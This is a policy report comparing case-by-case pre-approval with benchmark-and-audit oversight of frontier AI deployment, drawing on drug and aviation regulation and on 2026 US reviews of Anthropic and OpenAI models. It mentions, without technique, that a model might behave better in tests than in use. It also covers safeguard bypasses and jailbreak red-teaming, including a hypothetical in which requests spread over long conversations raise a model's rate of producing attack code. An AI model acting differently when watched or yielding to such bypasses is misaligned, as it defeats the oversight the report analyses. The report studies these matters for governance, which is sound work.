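# Pre-approval or benchmarks: two ways to oversee the deployment of frontier AI

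## What a deployment decision is and how an outsider can oversee it

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Legislators needed something easier to measure, so *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

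Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A deployment decision is the developer's choice to put a model to use. A developer may face this choice several times for one model, since it can use the model internally, share it with a few partners, sell access to the public or give the weights away.

An overseer is a public or private body outside the developer's management with a recognised role in checking deployment decisions. It can use pre-approval, where the developer must wait for the overseer's approval before a particular deployment. Or it can use a benchmark arrangement, where it sets performance benchmarks in advance, arranges fines, liability or other incentives so that the developer is worse off if it misses them, and audits the decisions where problems are most likely. How much an overseer gives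 up by choosing benchmarks over pre-approval depends a good deal on whether anyone can reverse a deployment.

### From internal use to published weights

Companies usually deploy a model internally before they release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced future systems will all start this way. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and they describe conditions quite different from those customers encounter. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The model may read the company's private code, write new code and launch training runs. Outsiders see very little of this because there are no customers to report problems and no independent researchers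 testing the model.

A legal definition of deployment can leave out internal use. The California statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and it covers internal use separately. A large developer must explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", and must send the state summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months. Kwon and Casper point out that the statute doesn't define "extensively". In comparing ways of oversight, this report treats the decision to use a model internally like any other deployment decision.

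Developers often give selected partners access next. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld from the public Claude Mythos Preview, a model strikingly good at finding security flaws in software. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, the company instead let a few dozen security vendors and technology firms, along with the US government, test it. In a general release, anyone who signs up can use the model through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on machines run by the developer or its cloud provider. The last option is to publish the weights for download.

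As long as only the developer holds the weights, it keeps a good deal of control. It can watch how people use the model, cap or revoke their access, patch the safeguards or shut the model down. Anthropic had to shut down Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its public release. The US Commerce Department, citing reports that users could override the model's guardrails, ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals within 90 minutes; Mondaq reports that Anthropic responded by disabling the most powerful version. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticised the whole episode, noted that Fable returned some weeks later with new guardrails. A developer can therefore withdraw a model and restore it, but it cannot recall attack code that a user has already copied out. Internal use has the same limit, because a company can switch a model off quickly and still have the software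 it wrote and the successor it helped to train.

A developer can reverse partners' access to a model only if they use it without receiving a copy of its weights. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. According to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites within a week. Theft can also put a model's weights beyond the developer's control, even before any deployment.

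Publishing the weights is the one stage that nobody can undo. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call it one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer control that copy, and its new owner can remove the safety mechanisms, connect the model to other tools and pass the result on. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes everything done before such a release more important.

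### Who decides, and on what evidence

The best-known model for pre-approval is how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles new drugs. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may proceed. Both parts are necessary, so the many rules that require testing or disclosure without giving the regulator a veto are not approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sketches such a regime for frontier AI, adds that the tests must demonstrate the product's safety.

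| | Pre-approval | Benchmark arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the deployment decision final | The overseer | The developer |
| When the overseer acts | Before each deployment that the rule covers | Before, in setting the benchmark; afterwards, in auditing and penalising |
| Evidence | A file on this model, with tests that the overseer can extend | The developer's own measurements, plus whatever an audit turns up |
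| Burden of proof | The developer must show that deployment is safe enough | The developer must measure and keep records; the overseer must find the breach |
| If the overseer does nothing | The model waits | The model goes out |

The bottom row probably matters most in practice. If the overseer is understaffed, slow or inattentive, releases are delayed under pre-approval but go ahead unexamined under the benchmark arrangement.

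A performance benchmark is a result that the developer must achieve, or a limit that it must not pass. AI researchers normally use "benchmark" to mean a set of tasks on which they score a model, which is a test suite. A test suite is one way to check whether a developer has met a performance benchmark, much as a radar gun checks whether a driver has kept to the speed limit. Tse and colleagues adopt limits of this kind to guide decisions about release, with "red lines" marking unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" giving early warning. A developer can pass the test suite and still miss the benchmark if the suite leaves out the situations in which the model fails.

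Several other arrangements, including notification and voluntary testing, can be mistaken for pre-approval. Under California's notification requirement, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, but does not have to wait for a reply. Testing is formally voluntary under the US executive order of June 2026. The government asks developers for up to 30 days of early access, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports. However, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, already calls the resulting system "de facto" licensing.

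A licence for the company is harder to classify, but it fits the benchmark arrangement better than its name suggests. Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either the activity or the entity. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) describes both. Under the first, a developer needs a separate licence to deploy each model, which is pre-approval. Under the second, it obtains a single licence before it starts and keeps it by meeting conditions throughout. A developer with a company licence would make its own deployment decisions, just as a licensed bank makes loans without asking its supervisor about each one, and the threat of losing the licence would give it a reason to make them well.

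### Wrong releases and wrong holds

A wrong release is the deployment of a model that the developer should have held back. A wrong hold is the refusal or delay of a model that the developer should have released. Statisticians would call these Type I and Type II errors. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, illustrates both with examples from medicine. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed a doubled rate of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist suggested that the drug had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. Critics of the FDA blamed the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a heart drug, for more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Neither estimate is solid. The first comes from a memorandum that was controversial at the time, and Carpenter and Ting know of no study that has confirmed the second. Even so, the estimates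 make it hard to treat a hold as harmless. Intriligator, in *Drug Evaluations*, complains that American drug testing guards against bad approvals but ignores the harm of keeping good drugs from patients.

Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other, because a reviewer sees evidence about a model and never its true quality. Some dangerous models test well and some harmless ones test badly, so a stricter standard stops more of both. Adding reviewers does not remove this trade-off. Suppose that a reviewer wrongly clears 20 in every 100 bad models and wrongly stops 10 in every 100 good ones. If two such reviewers, judging independently, must both say yes, they clear only 4 in 100 bad models but stop 19 in 100 good ones. If one yes is enough, they stop only 1 in 100 good models but clear 36 in 100 bad ones. These figures are invented, but Carpenter and Ting report the same pattern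 from earlier research on administrative structure, where successive checks reduce bad approvals and increase bad refusals, and parallel routes to approval do the reverse.

Better evidence, such as the results of a more accurate test, can reduce both errors at once, but it usually takes time to gather. Holding back a good model during that time is a wrong hold, and the harm it does depends on who is waiting. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the delay separately for each actor. This seems right, because an attacker who already has a comparable model loses little when a developer holds back a new one, while a hospital's security team with no substitute may lose months of protection.

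A wrong release is a serious error when its harm is large and difficult or impossible to undo. For scale, California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Releasing a model to forty vetted partners can be sound even if offering the same model as a public download would be a serious error. Since a developer can still publish next year a model it withholds today, there is a fair case for setting a higher bar for public downloads. Tse and colleagues make this case, arguing that the capability levels that trigger precautions should be more conservative for open weights.

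### One model under both arrangements

Tidewater, an invented developer, finishes training a model called Marlin in March. Marlin is very good at finding flaws in software. Tidewater has trained the public version to refuse requests for attack code, and wants a general release in April.

Under pre-approval, Tidewater needs the overseer's approval for any deployment outside the company. It starts using Marlin internally at once, which the rule allows. In April it submits its file, which includes a test in which prohibited requests produced working attack code 0.4 times in 1,000. The overseer's reviewers notice that every request in the test was a single message. They ask Tidewater to repeat the test with requests spread over long conversations, and the rate rises to 6 in 1,000. In June they refuse general release but allow access for forty security firms. Tidewater repairs the safeguards,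 applies again and receives approval in September. No member of the public has used the flawed version. However, the public would have had to wait for the review even if Marlin had been sound, and if the reviewers had not thought of long conversations, the flawed version would have been released with official approval.

Under the benchmark arrangement, the overseer sets a limit in January, before Marlin exists. At most 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests may produce working attack code, whether the request comes in one message or is spread over many. Tidewater faces a heavy fine if it misses the limit, and it is liable for the damage. In April, Tidewater decides whether to release Marlin. To avoid the fine, its managers might test long conversations themselves, find the rate of 6 in 1,000 and hold Marlin back until they have fixed the problem. In that case, the incentives would have prevented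 the wrong release without a reviewer.

If a rival is instead about to launch, Tidewater might test only single messages, record its 0.4 and release Marlin in April. In June, auditors choose to examine Marlin because its hacking ability has jumped since the previous model, and they find the flaw. The overseer fines Tidewater and orders it to withdraw Marlin, which it does the same day. By then the public has had the flawed version for two months, and whether the arrangement worked depends on what people did with it in that time. If Tidewater had published the weights in April, the audit would have found the same flaw, but the withdrawal order would have affected only Tidewater's own copy.

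The benchmark arrangement should be compared with a competent reviewer, one who would think of long conversations, rather than a perfect one. Some dangers show up only in use. Anderljung and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that you have to deploy a model to a million people before you discover some of what it can do. Flaws that no reviewer would have found do not count in favor of having one. But if a reviewer would have caught an error, a fine or an audit report that arrives after the damage does not count as catching it, however large the fine. The central question is how often benchmarks, incentives and audits would prevent a wrong release that a competent case-by-case reviewer would have stopped, or detect it before serious harm.

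## Case-by-case approval: how it works and what it assumes

Approval regulation combines mandatory testing with a veto, and Carpenter and Ezell argue that each power strengthens the other. A regulator that needs test results for its decision has a reason to write detailed rules for the tests and to check that firms follow them. A firm that needs approval will test more than it otherwise would, because the regulator probably sets a higher bar for launching a product than the firm does. Firms also want the regulator to think well of them when they seek approval for their next product. This applies even to very profitable drug companies, because new drugs earn more than old ones, partly due to patents.

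Two detailed proposals apply case-by-case approval to AI. One borrows from aircraft certification and the other from the approval of drugs and medical devices.

### Certifying a model like an aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of airliner before the manufacturer can sell it. *Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's procedure for an imaginary Federal AI Administration, which would oversee any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 computing operations. The agency could also oversee a smaller model if its design were unusual.

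The developer needs authorisation to train a model, well before it has anything to deploy. It first reports how much computing power it plans to use, then submits an application describing the model's design and data, the training timetable, and the measures that will keep the model safe and its weights secure. The developer also predicts how well the model will perform at several checkpoints during training. A board of independent machine-learning experts and agency officials examines the application, and the agency decides which safeguards to require based on the predictions. A developer may pay for safeguards it doesn't need if it overestimates the model's performance, and it risks an interruption if it underestimates it. The board can halt the run if a model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast.

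While the model trains, the agency and the developer agree on what would count as safe. The agency leads the drafting of a "certification basis", a list of requirements for deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. In aviation, these requirements are very exact. For instance, a twin-engine airliner that has climbed to 400 feet after take-off must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. Unusual designs get additional requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. When training ends, the developer runs its experiments and the agency checks the results. A model that meets every requirement receives a deployment card, which sets out where the developer may use it and what precautions the developer must keep taking afterwards.

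The list of requirements is the hardest part. *Certified Safe* says each requirement should be specific and testable, and the list should be complete enough that any model satisfying it is ready to deploy. It acknowledges that these aims conflict, because highly specific requirements can miss something important while giving an impression of safety. For example, a certification basis for Marlin, the hypothetical hacking model from the previous section, might have set a precise limit on working attack code but not covered long conversations.

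### Approving a model like a drug

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, drew on interviews with 20 experts and on how the FDA regulates its riskiest class of medical devices. It suggests that an approval gate works best once reviewers can identify a risk but before the risk has spread. For a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build products, it places the main gate just before the developer makes the model widely available.

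By then the developer would have notified the regulator of its large training run and documented its data. Outside auditors would have examined the model, and red teams would have tried to break it by attacking it as a malicious user would. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants an equivalent of clinical trials. A drug company typically tries a drug on fewer than 100 people, then on several hundred, then on as many as 3,000. An AI developer could similarly start with a small group of vetted researchers. A company that wanted to use an approved model in a critical setting, such as an energy system, would need a second approval from that sector's regulator, though it could rely on much of the work already done.

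The two schemes differ most in timing. In *Certified Safe*, the agency can refuse approval before training begins, which gives it some control over models that developers use only internally. Drug-style approval comes too late for that, and the earlier stages require only notification and documentation. But it would be less demanding for a new regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute would let the first approvals rest on disclosure and exploratory evidence, and introduce fixed thresholds once there were agreed standards to base them on.

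### Four premises behind the veto

The case for either scheme rests on four premises: some harms cannot be undone, the developer knows more about its model than the public does, it has reasons to take risks the public would refuse, and a veto makes the developer produce evidence it would otherwise withhold or never collect.

Drug regulation is an example of case-by-case approval. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments. They recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died. A year later Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

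This premise is even stronger for published weights than it was for the elixir. It is weaker for a model that the developer can switch off, where much depends on how quickly the harm occurs. Unlike a drug that fails its trials, a model can do harm without being released, because a thief can use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether regulators would have to approve large training runs as well as deployments. If the main worry is theft or reckless internal use, requiring approval only at public release does not address it.

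The second premise, that the developer knows more, is true. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that ChatGPT's release surprised governments, and developers' documentation of their models has been patchy. But a regulator can use a veto to extract only what the developer knows or can find out, and with a frontier model that may not be enough. Drug reviewers, by contrast, have a good idea of what might go wrong. They know that many drugs can damage the liver and how to measure the damage, and they can estimate from trials with thousands of patients how often it will occur.

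AI reviewers have no such list. Carpenter and Ezell borrow the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can name the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. With AI, they add, there may also be events that nobody has thought of. They compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than in use. They think this mismatch between AI evaluation and a field with large samples and well-defined risks is perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI.

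The objection lowers the standard benchmarks would have to match, because a competent reviewer would catch fewer serious errors than the comparison with drugs suggests. But it doesn't favor benchmarks, because whoever sets a limit in advance has to imagine the harm before the model exists, while a reviewer can at least examine the finished model and investigate anything strange.

Supporters of approval reply that regulators learn by doing. The first American drug law, in 1906, let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale but gave it no general veto. Congress added the veto in 1938 and the requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and the statistics of clinical trials matured. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's view, the regulator gains expertise at each approval gate. This is a good reason to start collecting evidence early. Carpenter and Ezell make a version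 of the argument themselves, but they see a problem with relying on it, because drug regulators learned a lot from disasters and the worst AI disasters might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

The third premise is that a developer's interests differ from the public's. The developer collects much of the reward from a successful launch, while the losses from a catastrophe would fall mostly on other people. *Certified Safe* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to speed through testing to meet a launch date. Of the premises, this is the one that other policies can most directly weaken, by making the developer pay for the harm, and a veto adds less as the developer's interests move closer to the public's. Drug companies, for example, already recall almost all dangerous products voluntarily, because continuing to sell them would ruin their finances and reputation.

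Drug companies' behavior after approval gives some support to the fourth premise, that a veto produces evidence. When the FDA approves a drug, the company often commits to further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that by 2013 the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments and had submitted another 8 for review. A missing study can keep a drug off the market before approval, but afterwards the company is already selling it. The comparison is rough, since some long studies would have been unfinished anyway, but it is a reason to worry about relying on duties that continue after release.

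A veto produces good evidence only if the regulator can tell which tests took place. This is fairly easy with drugs, because the company registers the drug before trying it on people, and hospitals, ethics boards and outside statisticians all see parts of the trial. But an AI developer can test a model on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. The regulator might see only the favorable results, or it might see every result without realizing that the tests were poor. The developer could also submit one model and deploy another.

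*Certified Safe* would address this by giving the agency strong inspection powers and protecting whistleblowers. Bank supervision shows how much labor inspection could involve. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and regulators receive hundreds of measurements from each bank every quarter.

### What the approval covers, and whom

An AI model changes all the time, whereas every pill of an approved drug contains the same molecule. The model's developer retrains it on new examples, and customers connect it to software that lets it browse the web or run programs. Any of these changes may alter what it can do. If each one needed a new approval, the regulator would get more applications than it could review, but if none did, the approved version would soon no longer be the one in use. Regulators may also learn little about one version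 from reports about another.

The FDA's handling of medical software suggests a partial solution. A company can include in its application a plan describing the updates it expects to make. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without asking again, though a new use still needs a new approval. This seems to be the best reply to the objection, at least for changes a developer can foresee.

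Another FDA shortcut, a less encouraging one, lets a company get a device cleared quickly by showing that it resembles one already on the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute says this leads to "predicate creep", in which each device resembles the one before but the latest is very different from the original. With a similar shortcut for AI, a developer that released a slightly more capable model every few months could end up with one far more capable than the model first approved.

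Responsibility is also split among the company that trains the model, another that adapts it, and a third that sells it to the public. The company that makes the riskiest choices may be the least able to test them, because it lacks the original developer's expertise and inside information. Doctors provide a second safeguard for drugs by deciding who should take them, but AI has no comparable profession. Requiring a second approval for sensitive uses would help when a company can apply for it, but if the weights are public, an anonymous user can change the model without seeking approval.

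For now, the original developers are at least easy to find, because training at the frontier requires enormous data centers, which are hard to hide. It is uncertain how long this will last, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. *Certified Safe* notes that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion, on a common test of knowledge. Increasingly capable models would therefore fall below a fixed computing threshold unless the regulator kept lowering it and took on many more applicants.

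Developers could also move abroad to avoid a strict regulator. Carpenter and Ezell take this seriously, since harm from a model can cross borders easily, but the drug industry offers some reassurance. Europe once regulated drugs more leniently than the United States but moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider it the stricter of the two.

### What reviewers have caught and missed

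The FDA's most famous success was keeping thalidomide off general sale in the United States. Doctors in many other countries prescribed the sedative to pregnant women. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives an estimate of 80,000 miscarriages and infant deaths worldwide, and 20,000 children with deformities. As a result of the FDA's decision, the United States had 17 known cases.

Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA had not objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge of the thalidomide application, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and asked for more, which restarted the 60-day period. At first she did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, but she thought the safety data were poor and was concerned by reports of nerve damage in adults. A good reviewer can therefore stop a serious error without predicting it, by refusing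 to accept inadequate evidence. A benchmark fixed in advance probably could not do this unless it also set a standard for the evidence.

Like Kelsey, FDA reviewers today work to deadlines, which the agency has accepted since 1992 in return for fees from drug companies. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. To test whether the deadlines affected the quality of decisions, it compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the deadline group, and the odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

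Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates were very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8 for the first. FDA staff also disputed the data, and the journal published a correction a few months later, so the original ratios should be treated with caution. A 2012 follow-up study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems. That link does not prove that haste caused the problems, because difficult drugs may both take longer to review and be more dangerous. But the finding is plausible, and it suggests a weakness that any AI regulator with a deadline would share.

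The Boeing 737 MAX is a clearer failure. *Certified Safe* recommends the FAA's procedure partly because American commercial aviation had only two deaths after 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the MAX's two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

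American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. A 2020 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by late 2016. By then, Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful than in its original design, but key FAA certification engineers were unaware of the change, according to the report. The FAA therefore approved the MAX although the officials responsible had not examined the final version of MCAS, the feature that mattered most.

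The FAA did not use its power to withdraw approval well either. After the first MAX crash, its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond and let the MAX keep flying until after the second crash.

An AI regulator would face strong pressure to delegate in the same way, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The FDA has had similar trouble with outside experts. About a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. These cases don't show how often a competent reviewer catches a serious error, because nobody counts the dangerous products that companies improved or abandoned in anticipation of a review. They do suggest that a competent reviewer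 must be independent of the developer, have enough time, and see the product in its final form.

### Delay, politics, speech and scope

The most common objection to licensing is that it would slow everything down, but an AI review need not take nearly as long as a drug review. A drug's final trials alone can last one to four years, and the FDA then takes another six to ten months to decide. Drug trials are slow partly because each phase has to wait for the results of the last, whereas *Certified Safe* has the agency plan its tests during the model's months of training. Fees from developers could pay for more reviewers, as they do at the FDA, which gets around half of its $8 billion budget from the companies it oversees.

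This reply works better for a major new model than for a small update. Some updates repair safety flaws, and a strict approval rule would delay those too. A sensible rule would let a developer tighten its safeguards at once and require approval only for changes that might add risk, although it won't always be obvious which changes those are.

A second objection is that officials would abuse the power. They could refuse a model because they disliked its answers on political questions, or approve it quickly because its maker had friends in government. The dependence that encourages drug companies to behave well would also discourage an AI company from criticizing its regulator. These are real dangers, but governments can interfere without a licensing law, as when the Commerce Department intervened over Claude Fable 5. A statute that listed the permissible grounds for refusal, required written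 reasons and allowed an appeal to a court might leave officials less room for favoritism than they have now. It would work only if courts were willing to overrule the agency on technical questions, which they are often reluctant to do.

Case-by-case approval also faces a constitutional objection in the United States. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints, which are orders or rules that stop speech before it takes place, than to punishment afterwards. The FDA and the FAA have rarely had to face this problem because drugs and aircraft are not speech, but in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. If a court treated model weights the same way, the rule that developers bear the burden of proof could be in trouble. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court put that burden on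 the censor and required a quick decision from a judge.

Defenders of licensing can answer that weights are mainly a working part of a machine, and that nobody reads them to learn what the author thinks. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit rule that applies regardless of what people say does not need the *Freedman* safeguards. A regulator would have a reasonable claim to this exception if it tested whether a model can break into computers, but a much weaker one if it refused a model because of the opinions it expresses. The legal objection therefore gives a government good reason to keep its grounds for refusal narrow.

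The last objection is that a licence for models covers too much. *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (Castro, 2023) advised governments to write rules for particular uses in particular sectors rather than for the technology in general. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, similarly argued during the 2024 debate over an earlier California bill that the law should deal with what people do with models. A general-purpose model has thousands of harmless uses for every dangerous one, and refusing it a licence would block them all.

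Cost makes the problem worse. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that the expense of FDA-style testing tends to favor large companies. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may even depend on having few firms to supervise. If they are right, a licensing regime would work best in a concentrated industry and would help keep it concentrated.

The best reply is to divide the risks. Medical advice, hiring and lending already have regulators, who can judge better than any AI agency how a model performs in their fields. But no sector's regulator is responsible for a model's ability to help someone design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and once they have done so, a law about conduct can only punish them. This is a reason for a licence that covers only a short list of severe dangers and the few models capable of causing them. How short the list can be depends on whether anyone can measure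 those dangers before release.

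## Pre-release review in practice: the United States and China

The United States and China both reviewed AI models before release in 2026, and neither government called this licensing. The American system grew out of several interventions over a few months, under rules the government kept secret. China's system is older and has published pass marks.

### From an informal objection to an executive order

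In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking model it had kept from the public, bringing the total to roughly 120. The White House objected, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* attributed the objection to an unnamed official. Officials are known only to have told Anthropic that they disagreed, which has no legal force.

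A few days later, on May 5, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains. Testing those versions helps a good deal, because a tester who sees only refusals can't tell how dangerous a model would be if someone got past its safeguards. But the agreements gave CAISI no power to hold back a release.

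On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects military networks, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The government therefore uses the benchmark to identify which models it wants to examine, not to decide which ones developers may release.

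The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. News reports often describe the 30 days incorrectly as a wait before public release.

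The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats the point. However, this disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models. The order gave the government no new way to block a model, but another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already had.

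Its coverage is also narrow, because the threshold measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, that the review might be too short to find the risks, and that the order relies on existing funds.

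### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It also gave a small number of cyber-defence partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. On June 12, the company received a US export-control directive. Export controls normally restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad, but this directive barred access by all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the directive as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

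Accounts of how long Fable was offline differ because some count to the day the government lifted its controls and others to the day customers regained access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed the controls on June 12 and lifted them 18 days later, on June 30. Customers got Fable back on July 1, after 19 days. The government had already approved Mythos 5's return to a set of American organisations on June 26.

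According to Anthropic, government evaluators tested Fable's safeguards before the release. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published by the company, says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testing firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. It reports that the safeguards held up much better than those of any earlier model, and that nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic later added that CAISI researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its assessments by then, so the public has these findings only from Anthropic.

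The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around one part of the safeguards. The two sides seem to have disagreed about how much this mattered. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found they could identify the same software flaws as Fable had in the report. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could use the other models, and the 19-day hold was a mistake. The directive did not explain the government's concern, so outsiders have no government account to compare with Anthropic's.

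There is still a reasonable case for the order. An official who learns on a Friday that someone has bypassed the safeguards of a very capable model can't know by evening how much further the technique might go. Switching the model off is a reversible precaution against an attack that may not be reversible. This argument is strongest for the first few days, before anyone has checked the report. It is weaker as a justification for 18 days if the main question was whether other models could do the same thing, because a competent team could probably answer that within a week.

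Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawal. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. With an agreed cut-off, this scale would become a performance benchmark for withdrawal, and it would have made the dispute in June more specific.

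To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also stops more harmless requests from programmers. Regulators who demand ever stronger safeguards will cause many small refusals like these, which are easy to overlook because no single one makes the news.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week limited-access rollout that same summer. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the episode exposed gaps in the executive order's "up to 30 days" provision. Nobody outside the process could tell when the period began, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, also reports that roughly 100 organisations had been approved to use restricted models, with no published criteria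 for choosing them. A bank or hospital that lacks this approval has to defend its systems without tools that its competitors may already have.

By late July the government was close to finishing its framework, but Hess (2026) still listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the arrangement was truly voluntary among the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. The White House announced that it had met the August 1 deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

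Large developers had seen more of the framework than everyone else. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the government to publish it, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Leaving out open-source developers is odd, because the government cannot recall model weights once they are published. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner noted that it was also unclear whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American developers could lose testers such as the British institute that examined Fable.

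### Does the American system amount to pre-approval?

The American government used two different instruments in 2026, and they come out differently when judged as pre-approval.

| | Voluntary framework | Fable 5 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None; a developer may decline | Binding |
| Criteria | Classified | None published |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days of access; no public rule on extensions | None |
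| Reasons | No published duty to give them | No specifics in the letter |
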